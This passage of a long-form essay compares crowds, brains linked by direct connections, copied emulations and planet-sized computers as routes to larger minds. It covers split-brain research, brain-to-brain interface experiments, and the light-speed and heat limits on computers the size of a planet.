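He also argued that if thinking worked better in separate brains, evolution would have given people "four chimpanzee heads that argued with each other". But an animal with one body has to settle on one movement at a time, which is a good reason to have one head, regardless of which arrangement is best for science. He complained, correctly, that admirers of crowds have never watched a hundred people compete with a single mind whose brain was fifty times human size, but he hasn't seen such a contest either.

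He has guessed that researchers with brains four times the usual size would do better than four times as many ordinary researchers, though he calls the guess handwaving. Under the economists' rule, if λ is 0.6, four times as many researchers make about 2.3 times as many discoveries. The larger brains would therefore do better if they made each researcher more than 2.3 times as productive. Nobody knows whether they would, though the limits Hofman described make it less likely for brains built from biological neurons.

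### Hanson's economy of copies

Hanson thinks progress usually comes from many people who specialise and then share or trade what they make. His main example is Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better tools, which would then help build even better ones. By 1968 his team could demonstrate hypertext and video conferencing. But these tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a few important insights are rarely enough. Most tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

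Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had barely helped his engineers invent the next ones faster. An AI that improved its own thinking might get much more from each improvement. Engelbart's failure is therefore better evidence about human teams, whose brains stay the same, than about machines that can change theirs.

Hanson also argues that copying could transform the economy even if no mind became smarter than a person. In a common economic model, output is proportional to capital (such as machines and buildings) to the power 0.3 times labour to the power 0.7. Doubling capital alone raises output by only about 23%, because there aren't enough workers to use it all, while doubling both doubles output. Factories can already make machines quickly, and copying minds could let the supply of labour grow quickly too.

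If a computer running an emulation of a human brain could do a person's job, a factory that made computers would also be making workers. The economy could then double in about the time its factories took to produce a second set of machines and workers. Yudkowsky cites a forecast by Hanson that the economy would double in somewhere between a month and a year. At recent growth rates, the world economy takes about twenty years to double.

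Hanson described such a world in detail in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), where "em" is short for emulation. He expects most ems to be copies of perhaps a few hundred unusually productive people. A society of ems would pay to train one excellent lawyer and copy her as often as needed, which would remove one of the main disadvantages Yudkowsky finds in human groups. An em with too much work could also make a copy of itself for an afternoon to help.

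This case for numbers holds even if λ is low, because most work isn't research. Ten thousand copies of a good accountant can do ten thousand companies' accounts while hardly needing to talk to one another. Faster growth of this kind would make the world much richer, but it would not by itself produce thoughts that people couldn't have.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson's position is probably less relevant than it was in 2008, because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain emulation. But his economic argument applies to any software that can do a worker's job and is cheap to copy, not only brain emulations.

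His expectation that AI would develop through trade between many specialised systems is harder to defend. Yudkowsky argued in the debate that AIs with different designs would struggle to share what they had learned. If two of them saw the same apple, each would form a concept of it that the other couldn't read. He also doubted that anyone could build a machine with human-like skill in biology research and nothing else, any more than a country could have an economy that made toasters but not light bulbs.

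Hanson answered that commercial software makers try much harder than academics to agree on common standards. He called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right architecture would produce human-level intelligence. Since then, language models have learned a wide range of skills from huge amounts of text, which counts against that claim. But millions of people who knew different things wrote that text, and Hanson had also said that an AI would need to inherit much of what humans already know.

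### Chollet on civilisation

François Chollet, an AI researcher known for his tests of machine reasoning, goes further than Hanson. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he argues that civilisation does more of the problem-solving than any single brain. Like Henrich and Cannell, he mostly credits what people inherit from earlier generations, and thinks most of our intelligence is stored outside our heads. In his view, a whole civilisation would build a superhuman AI, and a single machine could no more build its own successor than a single person could build an AI from nothing.

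He adds that if brains mattered most, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems that had defeated everyone else, but they rarely do. He says many influential scientists had IQs in the 120s or 130s, as did many scientists who achieved little.

Chollet is right that a brain raised alone would achieve almost nothing. But even if a brain depends on civilisation, improving the brain could still help most. Chimpanzees that live among people have books and tools around them and still don't learn to read. IQ scores are weak evidence here, because differences between people are small compared with those between species. A machine that had read everything in print would start with much of the inheritance Chollet describes, so his argument doesn't show that it would gain little from being larger or better designed.

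His argument is stronger against a machine that works in isolation. If the next discovery depends on a thousand laboratories and factories, a clever machine still has to use or replace them.

### The cognitive profile of a crowd

A crowd's greatest strengths are its breadth of knowledge and the number of lines of thought it can pursue at once. It does best when the work divides into separate parts and a good result is easy to recognise. Looking for a new chess move is like this, because one person can find it and everyone else can check it.

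Voting can also make a crowd more accurate than its members. Suppose each voter has a 55% chance of choosing the better of two moves, and their errors are independent. The majority in a group of 101 will be right about 84% of the time, and in a group of 5,000 it will almost always be right. But if each voter has a 45% chance, the majority in the larger group will almost always choose the worse move. The errors of Kasparov's opponents weren't independent, since so many of them followed Krush.

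Adding people to a group raises the ability of its best member slowly. If ability follows a bell curve, the best person in a random group of 5,000 will typically be about 3.5 standard deviations above average, and the best in a group of 50 million about 5.5. Making the group ten thousand times larger therefore raises its best member's ability by about two standard deviations. Copying the best person would give every member that ability at once.

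A crowd's working memory is harder to describe. Its members can write down far more than any of them could remember, and together they can produce something new in practice. About a hundred mathematicians spent several decades writing the proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a branch of algebra. It fills more than 10,000 pages. People could check each part, but very few ever understood the whole proof.

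The crowd's internal delay is long, and its serial depth grows no faster than one person can think. If a discovery takes ten thousand steps, and each requires a day's thought about the one before, it will take about 27 years however many people help. People can take turns, but no one can start a step until the previous one is finished.

Adding people to a group cannot give any member a larger mind. If an idea makes sense only when one mind grasps all of it at once, each person might understand a part without anyone understanding the whole. One could argue that the crowd as a whole understands it, as the person and the paper tape simulating von Neumann do together, but even if so, no member of the crowd could explain the idea.

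## Human brains joined by links faster than speech

Kasparov's opponents had to put every idea into words before a teammate could use it. A direct link between brains would remove that step, and several writers have imagined groups of people whose brains exchange signals the way the parts of one brain do. Such a group might grasp an idea too large for any single member of a crowd.

### Bernal's compound minds

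The British crystallographer J. D. Bernal, in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), imagined people outliving their bodies as brains in sealed cylinders, supplied with blood by machines and wired through their nerves to artificial eyes and limbs. He reasoned that anyone who could connect a nerve to an electrical device could also connect it, by wire or radio, to a cell in another person's brain. People would first use these links to work together, then leave them on for longer and longer until the linked minds "functioned as a dual or multiple organism".

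Bernal expected each member to keep some individuality, because the connections inside a brain would always be denser than those between brains. Each brain would mostly pursue its own development and contact the others for common purposes, but they would share feelings and memories. A member might live for 300 or even 1,000 years and would pass nearly all its memories to the others before it died. A new brain would then take its place, so the whole could live indefinitely. Bernal also expected the members to specialise, with some looking after the rest and others handling the senses. He thought they might not all be equally important.

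Bernal asked readers to take the details as a fable, but he gave his general scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance of occurring". He treated the link between brains as an electrical problem and didn't explain how one brain would make sense of another's signals.

### An artificial cortex between two brains

*Coalescing Minds* (2012), by Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola, both computer scientists in Helsinki, proposes a way to link human brains. It gives the example of an economist who links his brain to a physicist's. Like Yudkowsky's superscientist, the linked pair might notice a connection that neither could see alone. Without the link, they could explain their subjects to each other, but they would first have to know which parts were worth explaining.

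The simplest way to join two brains would be to wire them together like the two halves of one brain. Sotala and Valpola think this would take at least millions of connections, and they expect it to produce a single mind with both people's knowledge and one focus of attention. Cutting the connections later would probably leave two minds again, and neither could access the other's knowledge.

One proposal is to give each person an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain that would work with the natural cortex as closely as the cortex's own areas work with one another. People could then connect their exocortices. The proposal assumes that all areas of the cortex process information using variations of one basic method, so engineers would need to copy only that method. The evidence comes from brains that adapt to unfamiliar signals. When researchers rerouted the nerves from young animals'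 eyes to the part of the cortex that normally processes sound, that part learned to process images. Adults who wear a device that turns images into patterns of touch on the tongue feel a tickle at first, but eventually feel that they are seeing. Mature brains are less flexible, though, and an adult who loses the area for colour vision may never see colours again.

Sotala and Valpola also rely on a theory of attention called biased competition. Suppose a drawing could be a duck or a rabbit, and the brain area that recognises shapes responds equally to both. If signals from other areas favour the duck, most of the cortex soon represents a duck. An exocortex with enough connections could take part in this process, sometimes influencing the cortex and sometimes being influenced by it. The cortex and exocortex would then attend to the same thing and form one mind.

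An exocortex might also allow several streams of attention at once. In a natural brain, two conscious trains of thought would interfere with each other because they use the same neurons. An exocortex could keep each stream's short-term activity separate but store what they all learned in the same connections, so each stream would remember what the others had learned. Copies of an AI model can share one set of weights in much the same way.

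Neither design clearly increases the number of ideas a mind can hold at once. If the economist and the physicist shared a single focus of attention, they would know twice as much but might still have the working memory of one person. If they had several streams, each stream might have the same limit. To grasp a larger idea, they would need a larger focus of attention, and Sotala and Valpola don't explain how a link would provide one.

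Sotala and Valpola expect people's sense of identity to weaken. If Albert and Bob merged into "Albob", he would remember being both men. Some theories of personal identity imply that Albert and Bob would both survive, and others that a new person would replace them. Sotala and Valpola compare minds that trade memories to bacteria that exchange genes and have no genetic identity to protect. If merging made minds more productive, those that didn't mind losing their identity could become more common. But people have secrets, and their goals can conflict. Two communists might merge to promote communism, then discover that one was a Leninist and the other a Maoist.

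### Speech and the corpus callosum

Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) found in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* that speakers of 17 languages convey about 39 bits of information per second. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities. According to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary from the French national research centre (CNRS), a syllable carries 5 to 8 bits depending on the language, equivalent to a choice among 32 to 256 equally likely syllables. Languages with less information per syllable are spoken faster. At 5 bits per syllable, a speaker would need nearly 8 syllables per second to reach 39 bits.

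Readers of Language Log's *Speed vs. efficiency in speech production and reception* (2019) objected that the sample left out several of the largest language families, and that all its Indo-European languages came from Europe. One also asked whether the measurements included emphasis, gestures and facial expressions. These criticisms are fair for a claim about all human languages, but even a tenfold error would hardly affect a comparison with the links inside a brain.

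The main link between the two halves of a brain is the corpus callosum, a thick band of nerve fibres. *Intrinsic organization of the corpus callosum* puts the number of fibres at about 200 million. In *An estimation of the absolute number of axons*, Rosen and Halgren (2022) got about 260 million by multiplying a density of 370,000 fibres per square millimetre, measured under a microscope, by an average cross-section of 689 square millimetres, measured from brain scans. A second set of data gave 110 million.

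We would need to know how much information each fibre carries to convert these fibre counts into a bit rate. If each of 200 million fibres carried one independent bit per second, the callosum would carry about five million times as much as speech. Neighbouring fibres may repeat much of the same information, so the real advantage could be far smaller. But the callosum would carry as little as speech only if each fibre contributed just one independent bit every two months.

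The comparison still partly understates speech, because a short sentence can call up much that the listener already knows. "The bridge is out" takes about a second to say and may change a driver's whole route. Much of the traffic in the callosum is also less like conversation. According to *The Corpus Callosum and the Visual Cortex*, one of the callosum's main jobs is to join the two halves of the visual field, since each side of the brain sees only half. Two complete brains wouldn't need a link for this, because each would already see the whole visual field. Some experiments also suggest that each side uses the callosum to inhibit the other, which may help to keep language on one side.

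### What changes when surgeons cut the link

Surgeons have cut the corpus callosum in some people with severe epilepsy to stop seizures from spreading. If an experimenter briefly shows one of these patients a picture of a spoon on the left, only the right side of the brain receives the image. Speech usually depends on the left side, so the patient may say that they saw nothing while their left hand picks out a spoon by touch. Outside the laboratory, most patients behave much as before. They keep their personality and their old memories, and they usually feel like one person.

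Michael Gazzaniga, a psychologist who has studied these patients since the 1960s, interpreted such results as evidence of two minds in one head. Sotala and Valpola rely on this interpretation when they describe joining brains as a split-brain operation in reverse.

Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) challenged the view that surgically separating the brain's hemispheres creates two conscious people. In *Split brain*, they tested two patients who had undergone this operation. Both could report, in words or with either hand, that an object had appeared on either side of their vision and roughly where, but they couldn't tell whether objects on opposite sides matched. The team concluded that the operation had divided perception but left one conscious person.

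Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), including Gazzaniga, replied in *Unifying control over the body* that two minds could produce the same results. Each side of the brain has some control over both arms, and one side can pick up hints from movements the other makes. This explanation is plausible for simple answers such as "left" or "right", which need little information. The dispute is hard to settle because few split-brain patients are available to study, and both sides agree on most of what the patients can do.

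A link may not need all its fibres to keep a mind unified. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander et al., 2025) describes a patient whose surgeons had cut all but about a centimetre at the back of the corpus callosum. The two sides of the brain still worked together normally. But the remaining fibres had connected them since childhood, so a new link of that size between two strangers' brains might achieve much less.

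Cutting the callosum can bring an advantage. Luck, Hillyard and colleagues (1989), in *Independent hemispheric attentional systems mediate visual search in split-brain patients*, asked people to find a target among other shapes. Split-brain patients searched about twice as fast when the shapes were spread across both sides of their vision as when they were all on one side. People with intact brains were no faster when the shapes were spread out. The callosum seems to turn two searches into one, which suggests that two people whose brains were joined could lose one of their lines of thought.

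### Learning another brain's code

Two people thinking of a lemon activate different sets of neurons, because their brains grew differently and learned about lemons from different experiences. No neuron in one brain has an exact counterpart in the other, so activity copied from the first brain into the second might land on neurons that represent a sound or the edge of a table. Wolfram similarly describes language as a way to package a thought from one brain so that a differently wired brain can unpack it.

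Sotala and Valpola reply that brains already learn to interpret signals from elsewhere. Each area of the cortex has to learn from experience what its neighbours' signals predict. Cochlear implants give some evidence for this. The implants stimulate the auditory nerve with only 16 to 22 electrodes, yet many deaf recipients learn to understand everyday speech without lip-reading. Sotala and Valpola expect that an exocortex would need at least days, and more likely months or years, to integrate with a brain.

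Experiments on rats also support the reply. According to *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation*, researchers recorded activity in one rat's motor cortex during a task and sent the signals to electrodes in a second rat's brain. The second rat learned to perform the same task. In another experiment, signals from the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, improved the performance of untrained rats. The tasks were narrow, so the rats had far less to learn than the economist would have to learn to use the physicist's knowledge.

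Two brains would probably also have to share experiences while they learned. Bob's brain could learn what a signal from Albert's brain meant if the signal always arrived when both men were looking at a lemon, but not if Bob was looking at trains while Albert was looking at lemons. Abstract ideas such as inflation would be harder to learn because nobody can point to them.

Learning a separate code for every partner would soon become impractical. A hundred people can form 4,950 pairs, and each pair would need its own training. Sotala and Valpola therefore suggest a standard interface, which each person would learn once and could then use with strangers, like a natural language. It could transmit tastes, images and whole scenes much faster than words could. But any standard would have to leave out whatever was peculiar to one brain, so some thoughts might still be as hard to share as they are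 in speech.

### What researchers have sent between brains so far

Existing links between human brains are much slower than speech. In *Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies*, Grau, Ginhoux and colleagues (2014) sent the word "hola" from a man in India to someone in France at two bits per minute, less than a thousandth of the speed of speech.

The team turned the word's four letters into 20 bits and repeated them seven times to guard against errors, making 140 bits. The sender imagined moving his hands for a 1 and his feet for a 0, and electrodes on his scalp picked up the difference. In France, a robot held a magnetic coil against the receiver's head. Pulses from the coil made the receiver see a flash of light for a 1 and nothing for a 0. At two bits per minute, the message would take 70 minutes. About 11% of the bits arrived wrong. When the team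 sent "ciao" to another receiver, the error rate was 4%. The repetitions allowed the team to recover both words.

The receivers said aloud whether they had seen a flash. The researchers had scrambled the sequence before sending it, and they decoded it from these reports. The receivers didn't experience the thought of a greeting. The experiment avoided the translation problem by using a code that people had agreed on in advance.

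Rao, Stocco and colleagues (2014) also claimed to have built the first such link in *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans*. When a sender imagined a movement during a computer game, a magnetic pulse to the receiver's motor cortex made the receiver's hand move. In *Playing 20 Questions with the Mind*, members of the same group had pairs of people identify an object from a list, using a link to send the yes-or-no answers.

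In *BrainNet*, Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2019) linked three people at a time. Two senders watched a game similar to Tetris and decided whether to rotate a falling block. They answered by looking at one of two lights that flickered at different rates. The receiver couldn't see the gap the block had to fill and relied on a flash, or no flash, from each sender. The receiver then chose by looking at a light, and the senders had one chance to correct the choice. Five groups played 16 rounds each and were right 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

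The researchers made one sender unreliable by corrupting that person's answers in 10 of the 16 rounds. The receivers learned to give more weight to the other sender. Each of the reliable sender's decisions shared about a third of a bit of information with the receiver's choice, out of a maximum of one bit. The group had a common task and something like trust, but the senders could have conveyed more by saying aloud whether to rotate.

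*Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces* (2026), a survey that discusses a future "Internet of Brains", still uses *BrainNet* as a standard example of linked human brains. Electrodes inside the brain can carry much more information than a magnetic coil outside it. The implant that Neuralink began testing in people in 2024 has 1,024 electrodes, about ten times as many as the best device Sotala and Valpola described for controlling a robotic hand. But the callosum has around 200,000 times as many fibres as the Neuralink implant has electrodes.

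### Copies that share goals but not thoughts

Some benefits of merging come from agreement rather than shared thoughts, and copies of one mind could agree without being linked. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) imagined superorganisms, groups of emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

Suppose an emulated programmer does her best work just after a good night's sleep. Her group saves a copy of her in that state. Whenever a short job comes up, the group runs a new copy from the saved one, keeps the result and deletes the new copy. Shulman thought this might make emulations several times as productive at tasks that take less than about an hour. The group could also try different teaching methods on thousands of copies and keep only the copies that learned best. A member of a superorganism would accept being deleted,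 perhaps because she regarded it as no worse than forgetting an evening, though a person who wanted to go on living would object.

Frequent deletion would also keep the copies' goals the same. Copies working for years in different places might come to want different things, so the group would replace each one with a new copy of the saved state before its values could change. Shulman thought that a government, whether a democracy or a permanent dictatorship, could staff a police force or an army with such copies and rely on all of them to stay loyal.

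Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that people with the same values can still coordinate badly. For example, a hundred copies of one rescuer who all want to find a lost child might all search the same wood, because each has the same idea about where to look. To avoid this, they would need to talk or follow a plan.

Hanson also pointed out that copies adapted to different jobs may be impossible to merge again. If the group always returns to one saved mind, it loses what the others learned, and the copy that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist. He thought contracts and property rights would provide most of the same benefits at lower cost. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation to end its life when it could no longer pay for its computing.

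Hanson is right that minds with the same goals don't automatically share knowledge. His proposal to replace loyalty with contracts is less convincing, because a copy that has agreed to be deleted may later change its mind, and somebody then has to enforce the agreement.

### When a cluster counts as one mind

Whether linked brains make up one mind or several depends on why we are counting. If we consider only what the cluster does, and not what it experiences, we can use three criteria. The first is shared memory, which means that when one part learns something, the others can use it without being told. The second is a single set of goals, which a cluster lacks if its parts would use resources to frustrate one another. The third is a single stream of decisions, which means that the parts settle on one plan before they act.

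| Cluster | Shared memory | One set of goals | One stream of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasparov's opponents | Only what they wrote down | During the game | Yes, by voting |
| Three people using BrainNet | No | During the game | Yes, the receiver's |
| Bernal's compound mind | Largely | For common purposes | Only at times |
| Two brains wired directly together | Yes | Only if their values fit together | Yes |
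| Several streams of attention in one exocortex | Yes | Probably | No |
| Shulman's superorganism | Up to the saved copy | Yes | No |
| Split-brain patient | Mostly, for old memories | Mostly | Disputed |

Ordinary people don't meet the criteria perfectly either. Someone who wants to stop smoking may hide the cigarettes from themselves, and most people have had trouble recalling a name they knew. So it makes sense to treat each criterion as a matter of degree.

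The criteria also matter for different purposes. Shared goals matter most to someone who fears a conspiracy of machines, because a superorganism could act against people even if its members never exchanged thoughts. A cluster needs shared memory to notice a connection between economics and physics. A single stream of decisions helps when the parts control one body or one budget, but hinders them when they could explore separate ideas.

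The density of connections alone does not determine whether linked brains would become one mind. Bernal thought linked minds would stay distinct because each brain had more connections inside than outside, but the same is true of each half of an ordinary brain. Rosen and Halgren estimate that two areas on the same side typically share about 6,200 fibres, while two areas on opposite sides share about 1,300. They also calculate that fewer than 22% of the cortex's pyramidal cells, which carry most of its long-distance signals, reach beyond their own area. If a single human mind can work with such sparse connections, several linked brains could become one mind even if most of their neurons communicated only with their neighbours.

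## A computer the size of a planet

No signal can travel between the parts of a mind faster than light, however many links join them. Suppose that, to stay in step, any two parts must be able to exchange a question and an answer within a time t. Signals moving at speed v can cover a total distance of v × t in that time, half out and half back. The mind can therefore be at most v × t / 2 in diameter.

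The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres per second. If a signal must be able to travel between any two parts of a brain and back within 10 milliseconds, the brain can be at most 0.6 metres wide. A sphere of that width has a volume of about 0.11 cubic metres, enough for 87 human brains.

Bostrom makes this comparison in the third chapter of *Superintelligence*, and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage. He gives 0.11 cubic metres for a biological brain and 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres for an electronic system, which he compares to a dwarf planet. A sphere of the larger volume is about 1,050 kilometres wide, slightly wider than Ceres, the largest object in the asteroid belt. Bostrom says the signals travel at the speed of light, 300,000 kilometres per second, but at that speed the sphere could be 1,500 kilometres wide,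 with nearly three times the volume. His volume fits a signal speed of about 210,000 kilometres per second, close to the speed of light in optical fibre.

The answer also depends on how much delay a mind can tolerate. In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, Anders Sandberg (1999) pointed out that a human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds. He calculated that a human-like mind running at normal speed could extend about 30,000 kilometres, more than twice the width of the Earth, which light covers in a tenth of a second. His limit is twenty times the 1,500 kilometres above because he allows ten times as much delay and counts only a one-way trip.

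### Size against speed

A mind that thinks a thousand times faster experiences every delay as a thousand times longer, so it must be a thousand times narrower to experience the same delay. The formula becomes v × t / (2k), where k is the speed-up.

| Speed-up | Greatest width, 10 milliseconds there and back in fibre | Greatest width, 100 milliseconds one way at light speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,050 km | 30,000 km |
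| 1,000 | 1 km | 30 km |
| 1 million | 1 m | 30 m |
| 1 billion | 1 mm | 3 cm |

A mind that runs ten times faster must therefore be ten times narrower, which leaves it a thousandth of the volume. *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* applies a similar trade-off between speed and size to communities of fast minds. It gives a maximum of 2.8 billion residents for a community running 100,000 times faster than people, and 2,800 for one running 100 million times faster. The maximum falls by a factor of a hundred for each tenfold speed-up, as it would if the residents were spread over a surface.

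The limit hardly affects a room. The room of 38,000 brain-sized units is about 6.9 metres between opposite corners, so even the stricter rule would let it run about 150,000 times faster than a brain. Its hardware could make it at most 38,000 times faster, so computing power would limit its speed before distance did. If denser hardware let it run a million times faster, a question and answer between opposite corners would seem to take 65 milliseconds, which breaks the stricter rule but is still a short delay for a mind like ours.

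A data centre a kilometre across could keep to the stricter rule only up to a speed-up of about a thousand. If it used the computing power of New Carlisle to run one mind 1.6 million times faster, sending a message from one end to the other and getting a reply would seem to take 15 seconds.

The limits in the table are best cases because they assume straight cables and no delay at either end. Real networks also need equipment to direct traffic, which adds delay. *Fermi Paradox and Transcension* (2012), a mailing-list discussion, puts the delay at an internet router at around 0.1 milliseconds, which would feel like 100 seconds to a mind running a million times faster. Connections inside a computer are much quicker but still add some delay.

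The LessWrong post *Subjective relativity time dilation and divergence* considers a mind running a million times faster than ours. To this mind, light would seem to travel at 300 metres per second, about as fast as a jet airliner, and a reply from a distant website would seem to take a day or two, so it would do better to keep a copy of most of the internet nearby. At a billion times normal speed, light would seem to travel at 30 centimetres per second. The post gives ten times that speed and concludes that the core of such a mind would have to fit in a desktop computer. By the table above, the core would have to be between a grain of sand and a walnut in size.

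### Three designs for a Jupiter brain

Sandberg's paper is about "Jupiter brains", computers the size of a planet or larger, though not necessarily anywhere near as large as Jupiter. The name spread through a mailing list for technological optimists in the early 1990s.

Heat, like signal delay, limits the size of these machines. A computer produces heat throughout its volume but can radiate it only from its surface, which grows more slowly than its volume. In a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg calculated that a sphere cooled only by radiation can have a radius of at most 3σT⁴/P, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, T is the highest temperature the material can withstand and P is the heat produced per cubic metre. At 3,600 kelvin, just before ordinary matter melts, a sphere producing 100 watts per cubic centimetre, a little more than the chips of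 the time, could have a radius of at most 29 centimetres. If it produced as much heat per litre as a human brain, the limit would be 2 kilometres. Pumped coolant and large radiators would allow bigger machines, but the pipes take up space and lengthen the delays.

A planet-sized computer therefore has to produce very little heat. Sandberg's first design, Zeus, does this with reversible computing. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy use only for erasing bits, so a computer can in theory avoid it if each result preserves enough information to recover the inputs. Adding two numbers is reversible, for example, if the machine keeps one of them along with the sum. Some operations can't be reversed. Correcting an error turns several possible wrong states into one right state, and a machine can't undo recording unpredictable information from the outside world.

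Zeus is a nearly solid sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. If it were much larger, its own weight would crush the diamond at its centre. Fusion reactors outside a surrounding shield provide its energy. It runs at 4 kelvin, barely warmer than empty space, and radiates about 10 gigawatts, roughly ten times the power capacity of the New Carlisle data centre.

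Sandberg divided Zeus into nodes 0.3 millimetres across. A node changes state in one picosecond (a trillionth of a second), the time light takes to travel that distance. Each node has about a hundred links, and one in a hundred of these goes to a distant part of the sphere. These few long links are enough to fill almost the whole planet with cables. The links take up about 2,200 times as much space as the nodes, for the same geometric reason that white matter outgrows grey matter in large brains. The nodes form a layer only 1,350 metres thick around the outside, like a cortex.

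The paper gives Zeus 5 × 10³⁷ nodes, but a layer that thick has room for only about 5 × 10²⁸. If each of those performed one operation per picosecond, Zeus would perform 5 × 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Its heat limit would let it erase only 2.6 × 10³² bits per second, or about 5,000 per node, so at most one operation in 200 million could erase anything. Sandberg suggested that such a planet-sized civilisation might choose to ignore the outside world because dealing with it uses energy.

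His other designs are less frugal. Uranos is a swarm of machines that surrounds a star at the Earth's distance from the Sun and runs on the star's light. Chronos is a ball of quark matter, a hypothetical material denser than an atomic nucleus. Its builders would make it from a collapsed star cluster.

| | Zeus | Uranos | Chronos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | 9,000 km | 150 million km | 100 km |
| Mass (kilograms) | 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10³⁵ |
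| Temperature (kelvin) | 4 | 395 | About 10⁹ |
| Power (watts) | 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10³⁹ |
| Bits erased per second | 2.6 × 10³² | 7.9 × 10⁴⁵ | 7 × 10⁵³ |
| Typical time for a signal to cross | 0.04 seconds | 11 minutes | 0.0003 seconds |
| Local steps during one crossing | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 7 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| The same wait at one millisecond per step | 15 months | 21,000 years | 10 billion years |

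The last two rows use a ratio that Sandberg calls S, the number of local steps that pass while a signal crosses the system. In a human brain, a neuron's cycle takes about a millisecond, and a signal travelling at 100 metres per second crosses a tenth of a metre in the same time, so S is about 1. The final row converts S into human time by counting each local step as one millisecond. Chronos is the smallest of the three, but it has the longest delays when measured in local steps because its parts are so fast.

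Zeus and Uranos require engineering far beyond ours but no new physics. Chronos is much less plausible. A non-spinning body of its mass would collapse into a black hole if its radius were less than about 740,000 kilometres. Sandberg relied on extremely fast rotation to hold it up at 100 kilometres, but he didn't show that this would work. Even if it did, the machine would use up the rest of its star cluster in a million years.

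### Robert Bradbury's nested shells

Uranos gives off its waste heat at 395 kelvin, a little above the boiling point of water, and colder machinery could use that heat. In the late 1990s the programmer Robert Bradbury proposed surrounding a star with several shells of computers, one inside another. The innermost shell would run on starlight and be nearly hot enough to melt. Each other shell would run on the heat from the one inside it, and the outermost would be almost as cold as interstellar space. He called this a Matrioshka brain, after the Russian nesting dolls.

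The colder shells could compute more with each unit of energy, because erasing a bit takes less energy at a low temperature. But they would have to be much larger. A shell that radiates all of a star's power must have a hundred times the radius to have a tenth of the temperature. If the shell at the Earth's distance is at 395 kelvin, one at about 40 kelvin would be more than three times as far out as Neptune, and light would take 28 hours to cross it.

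In an extreme case of this conflict, Sandberg calculated that a single shell around the Sun could erase the most bits per second if it were so large that sunlight took 26 days to reach it. He rejected this size as far too large because the shell would need too much material and its signals would take too long to travel. The most energy-efficient arrangement is therefore one of the worst for a mind whose parts must agree quickly.

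A mind the size of a galaxy would hardly have begun to think. Nautilus' *Can a living creature be as big as a galaxy* notes that the largest imaginable creatures "wouldn't yet have had sufficient time to actually do anything". A signal takes about 200,000 years to cross our galaxy and return, so there has been time for about 69,000 such exchanges since the Big Bang. A human-sized brain, in which each exchange takes 10 milliseconds, completes that many in under twelve minutes.

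### Fast regions and slow agreement

The speed of a planet-sized mind's thinking would depend heavily on where it kept its knowledge. A node in Zeus could perform a trillion sequential steps in a second if everything it needed was nearby, but a chain of thought that needed something from a distant region at every step could manage only about 25. Storing related facts close together would therefore make sense, but it would again make unexpected connections between distant subjects harder to notice.

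Such a mind wouldn't necessarily seem slow from the outside. Zeus could react to an event about as quickly as a person, even if it exchanged signals across its whole width before every decision. It would differ from a person in how much its regions could work out before it reacted.

Sandberg thought such a mind could stay unified the way a human mind does. Low-level systems in the brain handle most perception and movement quickly, while slower high-level systems step in when necessary. People tend to credit their conscious minds with actions that lower levels began several hundred milliseconds earlier, so they don't notice the delay. Sandberg conjectured that a mind with more levels could be much larger and still feel like one mind at the top. Its highest levels would be very slow but would seem to themselves to be acting in real time.

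This is a plausible account of how the mind might feel, but it might feel unified even if its parts disagreed. Split-brain patients usually feel like one person too, and researchers still dispute whether they are. Sandberg's lower levels are also simple in a human brain. The part that keeps you upright can't form its own opinion about where you should go. But a single node in Zeus could store about 10¹⁷ bits if it were all memory, based on the storage density Sandberg took from the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler. That is slightly more than the 10,000 terabytes that Izhikevich's brain simulation would have needed. Each grain-sized node might therefore hold a whole human-like mind, which would have to wait more than a year of subjective time to hear from most of the others.

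*Subjective relativity time dilation and divergence* argues that regions separated by such long delays would drift apart. When messages took months to cross a continent, people developed new ideas and ways of speaking faster than they could spread them, so dialects became languages and groups developed separate cultures. Messages now cross the world in a fraction of a second, and the post suggests cultures have begun to converge again. If minds ran a million times faster, the delays would again be like those of the Roman Empire or America before the telegraph, and if they ran a billion times faster, the delays would be like those of prehistoric times.

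Copying would only partly solve the problem. The post estimates that sending a mind of 10¹⁴ bytes over all the transatlantic fibre of 2011 would take about ten seconds, which is nearly four months for a mind running at a million times human speed. Regions could instead send one another only the changes. Bostrom suggests that a billion copies of a program could share everything they had learned in the past hour. But at that speed an hour contains 114 years of thought, so each copy would have changed a great deal between updates.

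Slowing the whole machine down makes each region larger, but it may not make the machine more unified. In his blog post, Sandberg considers a type of circuit that produces a thousandth of the heat when it runs at 3% of its full speed. A sphere of these circuits could then be a thousand times wider, but the regions that stay in step could be only about 32 times wider, so there would be about 32,000 times as many of them. The larger machine would perform far more operations in total but would be more divided. Sandberg concluded that planet-sized computers would probably use reversible computing or consist mostly of storage, since "processors by their nature tend to be hot and small".

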